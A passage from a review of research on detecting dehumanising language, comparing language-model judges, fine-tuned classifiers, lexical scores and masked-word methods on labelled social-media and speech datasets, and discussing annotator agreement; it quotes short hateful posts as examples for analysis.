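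Proponents also point out that a judge needs no training data. Saffari and colleagues argue that earlier detectors depended on small, specialised datasets, which limited how well they worked elsewhere and made them hard for researchers in other fields to use. With a judge, a researcher can measure something new by writing a new definition. Gerard, Mendelsohn and Lerman (2026), in *Unifying Models of Intergroup Hostility in Online Discourse*, did this for six kinds of hostile rhetoric, including dehumanisation, threat and scapegoating. They gave each model the definitions their human annotators used and asked for a yes or no. They then ran the best model, Qwen3-14B, on 2.86 million posts from TikTok, Truth Social and Twitter during the 2024 American presidential election, using a single graphics processor. Mendelsohn also led the work on the lexical framework, so at least one of its inventors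 now uses a judge for large collections of text.

Prompting a model reduces the number of labelled posts researchers need, but they still need some to test whether the judge works. Gerard and colleagues used only 100 for each kind of rhetoric. Researchers who have thousands of labels can probably do better by training on them, because Assenmacher and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on their collection outperformed the models they only prompted.

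Saffari and colleagues tested one fine-tuned classifier, which caught only 3.4% of dehumanising posts, and they take this as evidence of the advantages of large language models. The comparison is weak because the classifier was trained to recognise eight kinds of uncivil language, none of which was dehumanisation, so Saffari and colleagues used its "hostility" label as the nearest substitute.

### Judges and lexical scores on the same posts

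Saffari and colleagues compare the two approaches most directly. They use their two test sets of 1,812 posts each, half of them dehumanising. Slightly fewer than half of the non-dehumanising posts are hateful in the easier "mixed" set, while all of them are in the harder "hate" set.

The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, both released in early 2025, and two small open models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. They ran each model with the zero-shot prompt and with the other two prompts at each of the two cut-offs, giving five configurations per model.

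They also turned the four components of the framework of Mendelsohn and colleagues into yes-or-no detectors for single posts:

- **Negative evaluation** flags a post if its average valence is below 0.5 and its verbs also imply a negative attitude toward the group.
- **Denial of agency** flags a post if most of its listed verbs are low-agency ones.
- **Moral disgust** and **vermin** each flag a post if the vector for the whole post is close enough to the vector for the concept.

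A fifth detector flags a post only if all four components do.

Saffari and colleagues report accuracy and F1, but one can work out sensitivity and specificity from these because the size of each set is known. If H is the number of dehumanising posts that a detector catches and E is its total number of errors, then F1 = 2H / (2H + E), so

H = F1 × E / (2 × (1 − F1)).

In its best configuration on the mixed set, Claude had an accuracy of 84.60% and an F1 of 85.82%. It therefore made 279 errors on the 1,812 posts, and

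H = 0.8582 × 279 / (2 × 0.1418) = 844.

Claude caught 844 of the 906 dehumanising posts and missed 62. Its other 217 errors were false alarms. The table gives the results of the same calculation for every detector, as percentages, using each model's most accurate configuration on each set.

| Detector | Mixed set: accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Hate set: accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
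|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.6 | 93 | 76 | 78.4 | 92 | 65 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.7 | 68 | 77 | 68.4 | 68 | 69 |
| Mistral 7B | 67.4 | 89 | 46 | 58.1 | 84 | 32 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 50.3 | 70 | 30 | 50.3 | 89 | 12 |
| Vermin | 53.5 | 51 | 56 | 55.1 | 52 | 58 |
| Moral disgust | 53.4 | 53 | 54 | 54.8 | 54 | 56 |
| Negative evaluation | 50.4 | 3 | 98 | 49.8 | 3 | 97 |
| Denial of agency | 48.2 | 11 | 85 | 49.4 | 11 | 87 |
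| All four combined | 50.2 | under 1 | 100 | 50.1 | under 1 | 100 |

The best model judge did far better than any lexical score. The vermin and moral disgust scores were only slightly better than chance. Negative evaluation flagged about 45 of the 1,812 posts in the mixed set, and the combined detector flagged three. All three were dehumanising, so the combined detector had perfect precision, but it flagged too few posts to be of practical use.

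Model judges did not always perform well, however. Claude's advantage over Qwen came entirely from catching more dehumanising posts, since Qwen raised slightly fewer false alarms on both sets. On the hate set, only four of the twenty configurations had an accuracy above 60%, two with Claude and two with Qwen. The other sixteen had accuracies between 49% and 58%, and most had an F1 close to the 66.7% that a detector would get by flagging every post. Claude's accuracy ranged from 53% to 78% depending on the prompt and the cut-off. The researchers also picked the best configuration using the same posts on which they report its accuracy, so the top figures are probably slightly too high.

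Most of these models are weak by current standards, but size made a similar difference when Gerard and colleagues compared five open models. The smallest, Gemma-3-1B, caught 98% of positive cases across the six kinds of rhetoric, with a precision of 44%. Since 44% of the test cases were positive, a program that always answered yes would have had the same precision. The largest, Qwen3-14B, caught 93% of positive cases, with a precision of 70%.

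Of the 906 other posts in the mixed set, 492 were not hateful at all. If Claude flagged the hateful ones at the same rate as in the hate set, it must also have flagged between 10% and 20% of the non-hateful ones. Some of these flags may be misreadings of negated or quoted attacks. Others may be correct, because the non-hateful posts include attacks on targets outside the dataset's definition of hate, such as the local council. If the prompt asks about every group mentioned, the judge should flag a post that calls councillors rats, but this would count as a false alarm in the test.

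### Dehumanisation or mere hostility

On the hate set, Claude flagged 318 (about 35%) of the 906 posts that annotators had given some other hate label. Saffari and colleagues break these errors down by type, and do the same for Mistral using its zero-shot prompt.

| Type of hate | Posts | Flagged by Claude | Flagged by Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derogation | 652 | 283 (43%) | 523 (80%) |
| Animosity | 209 | 18 (9%) | 108 (52%) |
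| Threats | 36 | 17 (47%) | 33 (92%) |
| Support for hateful entities | 9 | 0 | 3 (33%) |

Nearly nine in ten of Claude's false alarms were derogation (open insults and attacks on a group). That is partly because most of the posts were derogation, but Claude also flagged derogation about five times as often as animosity, a subtler kind of abuse.

One explanation is that Claude tends to mistake fierce hostility for dehumanisation. For example, it labelled a plain threat to beat up the next member of a group as blatant dehumanisation, and did the same with a complaint that "illegals and refugees" receive public money while struggling workers get nothing. The cut-off may also explain part of the pattern. In Claude's best configuration on this set, a post counted as dehumanising only if Claude labelled it "blatant". Animosity is subtle by definition, so Claude may have labelled many of those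 posts as "subtle" dehumanisation.

The human labels may also be at fault, since annotators had to choose one label for a post that both insulted and dehumanised a group. Another post counted as an error by Claude tells a group to shut up and stay in the kitchen. The annotators labelled it derogation, but a reader could reasonably say it treats people as household appliances. If even a quarter of the 283 derogatory posts were also dehumanising, Claude's true specificity would be noticeably higher than 65%. Nobody has published a relabelling of these posts, so the size of this effect is unknown.

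A further experiment by Saffari and colleagues helps to separate these explanations. They gave Claude and GPT the hate set and asked them to choose the best of six labels, five for types of hate and one for "not hate", rather than asking about dehumanisation alone. The prompt included an example of each label. Both models still confused dehumanisation with derogation more than with any other label, and GPT labelled about a third of the dehumanising posts as derogation. Claude had a precision of 86% and a sensitivity of 71%. If these figures refer to the dehumanisation label, as they appear to, Claude wrongly applied it to about 105 of the other 906 posts, compared with 318 before.

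Claude's specificity rose from 65% to about 88% once it had "derogation" as an alternative, but its sensitivity fell from 92% to 71%. The average of the two barely changed, from about 78% to 80%, so Claude became little better at telling dehumanisation from derogation. It moved the borderline posts from the first label to the second, as one would expect if many of them fit both.

The same experiment casts doubt on the lower figures for GPT-4.1 mini, so it would be unwise to conclude much from them. With the few-shot prompt and the strict cut-off, the model flagged about 422 of the dehumanising posts in the mixed set and about 422 of the others, which is no better than chance. Yet when it chose among six labels, it had a precision of 89% and a sensitivity of 55%, which implies that it wrongly called only about 60 of the other hateful posts dehumanising. A model that can do this should not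 be at chance on the mixed set, which is easier. A technical fault, such as matching answers to the wrong posts, would produce this pattern, though the paper does not mention one.

Gerard and colleagues avoid the problem of exclusive labels by having annotators answer a separate question about each kind of rhetoric. A post can therefore count as both dehumanisation and negative evaluation, which they define as contempt that need not portray people as less human. On dehumanisation, Qwen3-14B had 91% sensitivity and 71% precision. The test contained 33 dehumanising posts and 67 others, so the model caught 30 of the 33 and wrongly flagged 12 of the 67, a specificity of 82%.

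These numbers are small, and the 95% confidence interval for the sensitivity runs from about 76% to 97%. The sensitivity may also be too high, because the researchers used GPT-5 to find likely examples before humans checked them. The test would therefore include few of the dehumanising posts that language models tend to miss. The specificity isn't comparable with Claude's 65%, since the 67 other posts did not all have to be hateful.

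But the specificity also greatly understates how well the model handles ordinary posts. Across the whole collection, Qwen3-14B flagged about 0.5% of posts as dehumanising, so even if every flag were wrong, its specificity would be over 99%. The judge's false alarms evidently cluster among posts that resemble dehumanisation, while it correctly leaves nearly all everyday posts about polls and rallies unflagged. This should reassure anyone who fears that false alarms will outnumber true cases when dehumanisation is rare. It is less helpful to a moderator who wants to treat dehumanisation more severely than insults, because the judge is unreliable on hostile posts.

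Better definitions would only partly help, because researchers disagree about the boundary between negative evaluation and dehumanisation. Gerard and colleagues classify calling a group stupid or immoral as negative evaluation, whereas Assenmacher and colleagues count both as implicit dehumanisation.

The hate set can show whether a judge recognises hostility without dehumanisation, but not whether it recognises dehumanisation without hostility, because every dehumanising post in the set is also hateful. It would exclude a surgeon's remark about "the gallbladder in bed four". A judge that relied heavily on anger as a clue would miss such remarks, and neither test set would reveal the error.

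### Whether the comparison is fair

Saffari and colleagues concede in their review of earlier work that the lexical framework is not well suited to short or noisy texts such as social media posts. Mendelsohn and colleagues analysed whole paragraphs because they found that single sentences gave too little context, and they trained their word vectors on every available article. Testing such a method on single posts therefore applies a tool designed for large collections of text to individual cases.

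Turning the scores into detectors also changed them. The original vermin measure uses the vector for a group label, but Saffari and colleagues used the vector for the whole post. This loses the connection to the group, so a post about rats in the kitchen may score as high as a post that calls people rats. The conversion weakened negative evaluation even more, because that part of the detector can work only on posts that contain a listed verb in the right grammatical position, which most short posts presumably lack.

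The cut-offs also put the lexical measures at a disadvantage. Vermin and moral disgust each flagged just under half of the posts in both sets, which suggests that the cut-off was near the middle of the scores. A different cut-off might have worked better, and an ROC-AUC would have shown how well the scores rank posts across all cut-offs. However, the test favoured the vermin measure in one way. The annotators' instructions mentioned vermin, so many of the dehumanising posts should contain the kind of words it detects.

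The comparison is fair enough for someone who must decide what to do about individual posts, and the lexical scores did much worse. But the researchers did not test lexical measures for studying trends in a newspaper, so the comparison does not refute that use.

Averaging over many posts would probably be an inefficient way to make up for these detectors' errors. On the mixed set, the vermin detector flagged 51% of dehumanising posts and 44% of others, a difference of 7 percentage points. The difference for Claude was 69 points. If the share of dehumanising posts on a platform rose from 1% to 2%, the share flagged would rise by about 0.69 points with Claude and 0.07 with the vermin detector. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the 5% significance level, both usual standards, one would need about 60,000 posts from each period with Claude and nearly 8 million with the vermin detector.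 These figures assume that each detector's error rates stay the same across the two periods, and a small shift in how often people discuss actual rats could easily hide a change of 0.07 points.

The original vermin measure, which never flags single posts, might do much better than this. To find out, researchers would have to run it and a judge on the same large collection and compare both with human ratings of how each group's portrayal changed. Gerard and colleagues have shown that the judge's half is feasible. They used Qwen3-14B's labels to trace how 2,513 political stories developed. Posts marking a group off as outsiders appeared before posts dehumanising it in 77% of the stories where one clearly came first. They did not run the lexical measures.

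## Whether model judges detect implicit dehumanisation

The tests in which Claude did well consist mostly of open comparisons between people and animals. Its best result on the mixed set of Saffari and colleagues also counted only posts that Claude had labelled "blatant", so that result is weak evidence of how well it judges subtler posts. Yet a model judge should have its biggest advantage over a word list on subtle posts, because they may not contain any word that a list would include.

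Model judges detect a good deal of implicit dehumanisation, but it is hard to say exactly how much, partly because "implicit" can mean two things.

### Two meanings of "implicit"

A writer may compare people to something non-human without naming it. For example, "A wild flock of Jews quickly flies away" never mentions birds, but readers can easily infer the comparison. A writer may also explicitly deny people a human trait without comparing them to anything, as in the claim that women have no morals.

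Both examples come from the guidelines of Assenmacher and colleagues, who classify the flock example as explicit and the claim about morals as implicit. Their categories depend on whether a text likens people to something non-human, but a text can dehumanise plainly or indirectly with or without such a comparison. The table sorts four of their examples by whether they make the comparison and whether they dehumanise plainly or indirectly.

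| | Stated openly | Left to the reader to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison to something non-human ("explicit") | "Republicans are hateful ugly creatures!" | "A wild flock of Jews quickly flies away." |
| Denial of a human trait ("implicit") | "Most Asians have no manners" | "Watching Republicans in Congress feels like babysitting a room full of toddlers." |

The right-hand column is the better test of a model's comprehension, but Assenmacher and colleagues report results by row. A detector could therefore do well on "implicit" dehumanisation by catching plain statements that a group is stupid, rude or immoral. Such statements are probably common in the collection, because a post that calls a group childish outright will resemble the researchers' search templates more than a joke about toddlers does.

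### Fourteen detectors on the same posts

Assenmacher and colleagues evaluated 14 methods on their expert-labelled test posts, for each of the four kinds of dehumanisation in their grid. They gave GPT-4.1 and two sizes of Llama 3.1 the same instructions as the human annotators, in both zero-shot and few-shot prompts. They also fine-tuned the Llama models and several smaller ones on other posts from the collection, and ran three existing general tools for detecting toxic or hateful language. The table shows the best average F1 scores across the four kinds.

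| Method | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, fine-tuned | 0.774 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 0.76 |
| HateBERT, fine-tuned | 0.74 |
| GPT-4.1, few-shot | 0.73 |

How good these scores are depends on the share of dehumanising posts in the test sets. If that share matched the full English collection, flagging every post would give an average F1 of about 0.40, and 0.73 would be a good result. If the test sets were balanced, flagging every post would give 0.67, and 0.73 would not be much better.

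HateBERT, a version of BERT adapted to abusive posts, has far less general knowledge than GPT-4.1, but it did about as well after training on at most a few thousand labelled posts. This suggests that many dehumanising posts in the collection have recognisable wording. It also suggests that GPT-4.1's main difficulty was learning what these particular annotators counted as dehumanising, rather than understanding the posts. Adding examples to the prompt improved performance by an average of 12%, which supports this second interpretation.

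Without examples, GPT-4.1 beat the Llama models but was still fairly weak, except on implicit mechanistic dehumanisation, where its F1 was 0.72. This is surprising, because posts that portray people as cold or interchangeable seem harder to recognise than posts that call them pigs. As expected, most of the other methods did best on explicit animalistic dehumanisation in English. GPT-4.1 may have done better because its instructions specify which traits to look for, and perhaps also because a language model wrote some of the examples the researchers used to find these posts.

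The toxicity tools did reasonably well on animal comparisons in strongly negative language, such as a post that likened Indians to a virus and called them unwanted everywhere. They tended to miss comparisons without negative words, such as the joke "My dogs are Republicans too, when one barks for no reason they all bark." Fine-tuned language models could detect posts like this one. Under the guidelines, the joke should count as explicit dehumanisation because it likens people to dogs. Detecting it therefore shows that a model can draw an inference, but not that it can recognise the "implicit" category.

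A tool that detects abuse will also miss some implicitly dehumanising posts. Of the 4,000 English candidates for implicit dehumanisation, crowd-workers labelled 2,362 as dehumanising but only 2,009 as offensive. At least 353 of the dehumanising posts (15%) were therefore not labelled offensive, and the true number is probably higher because some offensive posts did not dehumanise anyone.

Assenmacher and colleagues also examined the errors that most of their fine-tuned models had in common. The models had evidently learned more than a list of animal words, because they correctly ignored a post about the sexes of earthworms. But on the implicit categories, they struggled with counter-speech, which repeats a stereotype to reject it. One writer says a certain view would make people "brainless sheep", then adds that he doesn't think they are. Another repeats the claim that poor people leech off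 hard-working Americans, then adds "Yeah, right". Word lists make much the same errors with negation and sarcasm.

Other errors came from posts that anyone would find ambiguous. "They look the same as Turks and blend in really well among Turks" might imply that the people are interchangeable, or it might just describe their appearance. A model can hardly judge such a post more accurately without the surrounding conversation.

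This analysis covers only fine-tuned models, so it doesn't show whether prompted judges handle counter-speech better. They may, since their ability to follow an argument doesn't come from a few thousand labelled posts.

### Metaphors about immigrants

Metaphors are a more direct test of whether a model notices an unstated comparison. In *When People are Floods*, Mendelsohn and Budak (2025) searched American tweets from 2018 and 2019 about immigration for language that likens immigration or immigrants to animals, vermin, parasites, water, physical pressure, commodities or war. Their method adds a score from a prompted language model to one from vectors.

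For the first score, the model lists the metaphorical words in a tweet and assigns each to one of the seven concepts, or to none. The score for a concept is

word score = number of metaphors for the concept / ln(number of words in the tweet + 1).

If a six-word tweet contains "flooding" and the model assigns this word to water, the tweet's water score is 1 / ln 7, or 0.51, and its vermin score is 0. The logarithm keeps short tweets from dominating. Two metaphors give a score of 0.91 in an eight-word tweet and 0.54 in a forty-word tweet, so the shorter tweet scores 1.7 times as high. Dividing by the number of words instead would make its score five times as high.

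The second score derives from the vermin measure in the lexical framework. Mendelsohn and Budak wrote 104 short sentences that evoke the concepts without saying much else, such as "They flood in" for water and "They crawl in" for vermin. They converted each sentence to a vector, averaged the vectors for each concept, and calculated the cosine between this average and the tweet's vector. They used whole sentences because the word "water" alone put too much weight on tweets about migrants literally crossing the sea.

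To test the method, crowd-workers labelled 1,600 tweets, 200 for each concept and 200 for metaphors of any kind. About eight people judged each tweet. In the main analysis, a tweet counts as metaphorical if at least 30% of those people thought it was. The table gives the ROC-AUC at this threshold for the vectors, for GPT-4-Turbo (a model from April 2024) with the more detailed of two prompts, and for the sum of the two scores.

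| Concept | Vectors alone | GPT-4-Turbo alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 0.738 | 0.747 | 0.844 |
| Vermin | 0.697 | 0.599 | 0.727 |
| Parasite | 0.601 | 0.762 | 0.801 |
| Water | 0.669 | 0.795 | 0.819 |
| Physical pressure | 0.586 | 0.635 | 0.688 |
| Commodity | 0.589 | 0.691 | 0.712 |
| War | 0.662 | 0.649 | 0.712 |
| All concepts | 0.625 | 0.702 | 0.746 |

GPT-4-Turbo did better than the vectors overall, but the vectors clearly beat it on vermin, the concept most closely tied to dehumanisation. Adding the vectors improved GPT-4-Turbo's results for every concept. It also improved the results of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B under both prompts.

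This is the best evidence that vector similarity can still improve on a model's own output, but it has two weaknesses. One is that GPT-4-Turbo had to assign each metaphor to a single concept, while each annotator considered only one concept and could say yes to anything that evoked it. "Swarm", for example, suits both animals and vermin, and Mendelsohn and Budak use it to illustrate each. If the model assigned "swarm" to animals, the word did not count towards the tweet's vermin score, even if the annotators thought of cockroaches.

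The other weakness is that a count of metaphors is a very coarse score. Most tweets contain no metaphor for a given concept, so they all tie at zero, and ROC-AUC counts a tie as half right. Suppose that a model finds a metaphor in 45% of metaphorical tweets and 5% of the others, and that all the tweets in which it finds one get the same score. Its ROC-AUC is 0.70, and about half of the pairs of tweets being compared are tied at zero. If vectors rank 60% of those tied pairs correctly, the combined ROC-AUC rises to about 0.75, which is roughly the improvement in the study. Mendelsohn and Budak did not test a judge that rated each tweet from 0 to 100, which would produce fewer ties and might not need the vectors.

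GPT-4-Turbo was better at finding metaphors that more people noticed. When a tweet counted as metaphorical only if at least 70% of its annotators judged it so, the model's ROC-AUC was 0.802 alone and 0.844 with the vectors. At a 90% threshold, the figures were 0.845 and 0.859. The vectors therefore helped less with more obvious metaphors, which makes sense if they mainly pick up a general resemblance where no single word stands out.

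Mendelsohn and Budak then scored 400,000 tweets with GPT-4o and the vectors. They chose GPT-4o because it cost a quarter as much as GPT-4-Turbo and did not perform significantly worse. Conservative authors scored higher than liberal authors on all seven concepts, especially war and water. More extreme conservatives used more of every kind of metaphor, while more extreme liberals used less water and commodity language but more language evoking animals, vermin and parasites. Tweets with these creature metaphors also got more retweets, mainly when the author was liberal.

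Mendelsohn and Budak read the liberal tweets with the highest scores and found that some authors were expressing sympathy for immigrants, as in "they hunt them like animals, they cage them like animals". Some were paraphrasing conservative politicians to criticise them. Others aimed the metaphor at their opponents, like the author who called Melania Trump a "tick". The high scores therefore don't mean that people on the far left tend to see immigrants as vermin.

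The method counts such tweets because annotators were told to judge an author's language and ignore the author's stance. Mendelsohn and Budak defend this by arguing that even sympathetic uses make the metaphors seem acceptable. That may be true, but they tested the ability to notice a metaphor, which is only part of detecting dehumanisation. Under the guidelines of Assenmacher and colleagues, a tweet that repeats the word "rats" to condemn it should not count. A judge would have to notice the comparison and then work out whether the author endorses it, and the fine-tuned models often failed at a similar task with counter-speech. Some metaphors on the list may also not be dehumanising, since officials speak of "processing" passport applicants too.

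### Filling in the blank

Masked-word scoring falls between lexical measures and model judges. The researcher hides the name of the group in a sentence and uses a language model to calculate how probable various other words are in its place. The researcher does not give the model a rubric or ask it for a verdict.

Card, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Computational analysis of 140 years of US political speeches*, introduced this method to study how members of Congress talk about immigrants. They identified about 200,000 speeches on immigration from 1880 to 2020 and collected the sentences that mention immigrants. They also compiled lists of words for six kinds of metaphor: animals, cargo, disease, floods or tides, machines, and vermin. In each sentence, they replaced the mention of immigrants with a blank, as in "the tendency of ____ to flock together". BERT, which learned from its training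 to predict missing words, then assigned a probability to every word in its vocabulary. The score for a kind of metaphor is the sum over the words on its list,

score = P(w₁) + P(w₂) + P(w₃) + …

If BERT gave "birds" a probability of 0.20, "sheep" 0.10, "animals" 0.05 and every other animal word about 0 (invented numbers), the sentence's animal score would be the sum, 0.35. To compare two sets of sentences, such as those spoken by Republicans and Democrats, Card and colleagues took the natural logarithm of the ratio of the sets' mean scores. Means of 0.003 and 0.002 would give ln 1.5, or 0.41.

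The method can detect an animal comparison in a sentence that contains no animal word. One sentence with a high animal score describes "the herding of these" people into stockades. One with a high cargo score comes from a speaker who had voted against the dumping of foreign goods and also wanted to stop the "dumping" of undesirable immigrants. Hiding the group's name also helps keep the model's associations with that name out of the score, although the rest of the sentence may still reveal the group.

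Over the past two decades, Republicans used significantly more of this language than Democrats. Speakers also used slightly more of it about Chinese immigrants in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and about Mexican immigrants in this century, than about European immigrants in the same periods.

To check the scores, three of the researchers read a sample of sentences with blanks and rated whether an animal word could plausibly fill each blank. Their ratings correlated strongly with the logarithm of the model's probabilities (r = 0.73). This is good evidence that the method measures how naturally an animal word would fit, but weaker evidence that it measures dehumanisation, because animal words also fit naturally into many sympathetic sentences. For example, a speaker who describes people being herded into stockades may well be protesting against their treatment.

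Masked-word scoring would probably also miss most of what Assenmacher and colleagues call implicit dehumanisation. In "____ have no morals", the most likely replacements are presumably words for humans, such as "people" or "politicians", because people rarely complain about the morals of animals. The method is suited to finding unstated comparisons, but detecting denials of human traits requires a different method.

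Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *AnthroScore*, adapted the method to measure the opposite of dehumanisation, which is describing things as if they were human. They also hide the name of the thing described, but they compare only pronouns. If P(human) is the total probability of words such as "he" and "she" in the blank, and P(non-human) is the total for words such as "it", then the score for a sentence is

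A = ln (P(human) / P(non-human)).

A score of 0 means both kinds of pronoun are equally likely, and a score of 1 means human pronouns are about 2.7 times as likely. In a random sample of sentences about algorithms, models and other technical objects, the average was −3.28, so non-human pronouns were typically about 27 times as likely. Cheng and colleagues had two people label 400 sentences without seeing the scores. The sentences they judged to portray an object as human were significantly more likely to score above average.

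In principle, a low score for a sentence about people could indicate dehumanisation of any kind, with no need for a list of animals or machines. The measure also distinguishes weakness from a lack of humanity. A verb such as "struggles" implies low agency, so it counts as a sign of dehumanisation under the lexical framework's verb lists. Cheng and colleagues point out that it also implies an inner life, which makes its subject seem more human.

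But the measure has serious problems when applied to people. It relies on singular pronouns, while posts about groups mostly use the plural, and English speakers call both refugees and rats "they". Cheng and colleagues also warn that the model learns who counts as human from its training text, which reflects its writers' prejudices. They argue that this shouldn't matter for their work, because they measure descriptions of objects. *AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise uses the score to study how news articles and social media posts portray language models.

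Sentences that deny a mind are also hard to score correctly. One of the high-scoring examples in *AnthroScore* begins, "Large language models don't actually think". This still sounds like a sentence about a person, because people rarely say that an object doesn't think. A post claiming that a woman has no feelings could therefore score as humanising, as it could in the incel study.

### Comparisons that judges miss

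Saffari and colleagues read through their models' errors and concluded that the judges often miss dehumanisation when the writer only implies an animal comparison. They give three examples. The first is a riddle that asks whether a dog or a member of a certain group is smarter, and answers that dogs obviously are. In the second, the writer says monkeys frighten him because they are so much like a certain group, which reverses the usual comparison, as the joke about Republican dogs does. In the third, the writer tells animal rights activists to back off because the group is "the same" anyway.

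The models missed the riddle when asked only for labels, with or without examples, but caught it when also asked for explanations. The results were reversed for the post about monkeys. The models caught each of the three posts with at least one prompt, so they were not simply incapable of recognising the comparison.

Saffari and colleagues chose these examples from Claude's and Mistral's errors and do not report how common such errors were. Such errors can't have been very common for Claude, because its best configuration missed few dehumanising posts of any kind in the mixed set. But the annotators may have labelled many subtler posts as animosity, so the set probably contains few implied comparisons to miss.

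In *LLMs as Annotators*, Zhao, Siro and Hollink (2026) tested GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B on a related task. They gave the models 2,090 excerpts from Dutch newspapers of 1890 to 1941, each with one highlighted word, and asked whether the word as used there was potentially offensive by today's standards. The 88 words include colonial terms, names for ethnic groups and words with harmless uses, such as *wild*. A word can be offensive without being dehumanising, but the task similarly requires a model to judge a word by its context.

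With the prompt the researchers used for their detailed analysis, GPT-4o flagged about 76% of the uses that most annotators considered contentious and correctly left about 86% of the others unflagged. It produced nearly twice as many false alarms as misses. The researchers then read 50 excerpts to see where the model and the annotators disagreed. GPT-4o often made the kinds of errors one expects from a word list, such as flagging *primitief* ("primitive") when it described the state of a plantation and *koppensneller* ("headhunter") when it referred to a type of knife.

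The researchers also conclude that the models under-predict harm in figurative uses, but the evidence is weak because it comes mainly from two of the 50 excerpts. Both contain *lilliputter* ("Lilliputian"), a word for people of very short stature. One applied it to a small institution, and the other to people who look tiny beside the tower of Pisa. The annotators judged both clearly harmful, and GPT-4o did not. The model's answer is defensible, since neither writer was describing anyone with dwarfism.

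Some other apparent misses may be mistakes by the annotators. In some of the excerpts, *marron* meant "brown" rather than "escaped slave", and *homo* meant "human" rather than "homosexual". The annotators flagged these harmless uses more often than the model did, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that they may not have known the older meanings. The study is therefore stronger evidence that models overreact to sensitive words than that they fail to understand metaphor. GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B both date from 2024, and newer models may make fewer errors of either kind.

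### Word lists on implicit posts

None of these studies tested a plain word list on posts chosen for implicit dehumanisation. Assenmacher and colleagues did not include one among their 14 methods. Saffari and colleagues ran lexical scores but did not score implicit posts separately. Mendelsohn and Budak's vectors come closest, but they represent whole sentences and depend on a trained language model. It is therefore plausible that model judges detect implicit dehumanisation better than word lists do, but these studies did not measure the difference.

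The advantage of model judges over word lists on implicit posts might be smaller than one would think. Under the broad definition, many implicit posts say outright that a group is stupid, rude, childish or immoral. A list of a few hundred such words, applied only to posts that also name a group, would probably catch a fair share of them. It would also wrongly flag many others, such as a post that objects to people calling Arabs rude, but even the fine-tuned models had trouble with posts like that. The success of HateBERT is another reason to suspect that much of the implicit category is recognisable from its vocabulary.

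The judge's advantage over a word list should be much larger on posts that contain only innocuous words. The guidelines give an example about people who could be replaced with a dozen others. The words that signal dehumanisation there are "swap" and "notice", which no sensible list would include. The example is implicit mechanistic dehumanisation, the only kind on which GPT-4.1 did well with a zero-shot prompt.

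A researcher could check both guesses with little work, because Assenmacher and colleagues share their labelled posts on request. The researcher would only need to write a list of trait words, run it on the implicit test posts, and compare the results separately for traits that the writer openly denies and traits that the reader has to infer.

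## Agreement with expert and crowd annotators

The tests so far score detectors against a single label for each post. But people often disagree about whether a post is dehumanising, so even a careful reader would not get a perfect score. Whether a judge's score is good therefore depends on how well a person would do.

### How far people agree

The table shows how far the crowd-workers of Assenmacher and colleagues agreed, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, on some of the things they looked for.

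| | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| **Explicit dehumanisation** | 0.393 | 0.475 |
| Comparison to an animal | 0.577 | 0.702 |
| Comparison to a disease | 0.459 | 0.468 |
| Comparison to a "subhuman" creature | 0.275 | 0.358 |
| Comparison to an object or machine | 0.381 | 0.394 |
| **Implicit dehumanisation** | 0.286 | 0.436 |
| Portrayal as unintelligent | 0.392 | 0.693 |
| Portrayal as immoral | 0.333 | 0.366 |
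| Portrayal as cold | 0.155 | 0.255 |
| Portrayal as irrational | 0.124 | 0.165 |
| Portrayal as interchangeable | 0.102 | 0.142 |

People agree fairly well about whether a writer compares a group to an animal. They agree much less about "subhuman" comparisons, such as to monsters or savages, and hardly at all about whether a post portrays people as interchangeable.

The lowest figures probably exaggerate the disagreement. Alpha tends to be low for rare categories because annotators agree mostly by leaving the same posts unmarked, which would also happen by chance. Suppose two annotators each mark 5 posts out of 100 as portraying people as interchangeable, with only one post in common. They give the same answer on 92 posts, but their alpha is 0.16. Annotators may also agree that a post is dehumanising but disagree about the trait, since a writer who mocks a group's beliefs may be portraying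 the group as both irrational and unintelligent.

Much of the disagreement is real, though. Assenmacher and colleagues point out that annotators differ in background and sensitivity, and that short posts often lack context. One post reads "they're actually maggots over there", which could be an insult or a literal remark about maggots. The collection also has few clear negatives on which annotators could easily agree. Dehumanisation is not much more contested than related judgements. When the same English-speaking workers judged whether the explicit candidates were offensive, their alpha was 0.425.

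In Mendelsohn and Budak's study of metaphors about immigrants, the two researchers agreed with each other much more than the crowd-workers did. The researchers reached an alpha of 0.67 on 80 tweets they labelled independently, while the crowd-workers reached 0.32 on the full set of 1,600. The researchers had written the codebook, so they probably shared an understanding of borderline cases that it did not fully convey. Mendelsohn and Budak used the crowd's disagreement to measure how metaphorical a tweet is, rather than treating it as a defect. They scored each tweet by the share of people who saw a metaphor in it, so a tweet marked by three out of eight people scores 0.375.

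### What agreement with experts means

Three researchers labelled the test posts for Assenmacher and colleagues, following the same instructions as the crowd-workers. Before discussing their disagreements, the researchers agreed with each other about as well as the crowd-workers did, so expertise alone did little to produce agreement.

"Agrees with experts" can mean that a judge gives the labels experts settled on after discussion, or that it agrees with an expert working alone as well as another expert would, which is a much lower bar. Discussion can correct oversights, such as a missed pun, but it can also lead people to defer to whoever argues most firmly or to adopt an unwritten rule for unclear cases. A judge or crowd-worker given only the written instructions has no access to such a rule.

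The natural yardstick for a judge is how well one person would score against the settled labels, which one can estimate from alpha. Suppose that each annotator's answer is the truth plus some independent errors. Two annotators then agree less with each other than either does with the truth, because both of them make errors. The correlation between one annotator and the truth is roughly the square root of alpha. If *p* is the share of dehumanising posts, and an annotator flags that share of posts, her expected F1 is

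F1 = p + (1 − p) × √alpha.

For explicit animalistic dehumanisation in English, *p* is about 0.30 and alpha is 0.43, so a typical crowd-worker's F1 would be 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.66, or 0.76. Her average over the four kinds of dehumanisation would be about 0.69, or 0.79 if the test sets were balanced. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.73 with examples in its prompt, and the best fine-tuned model averaged 0.77, so both were probably about as good as a typical crowd-worker. This estimate assumes that the experts settled on the same labels a large, careful crowd would have converged on. If they didn't, a typical crowd-worker would score lower.

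### Nine models take a survey

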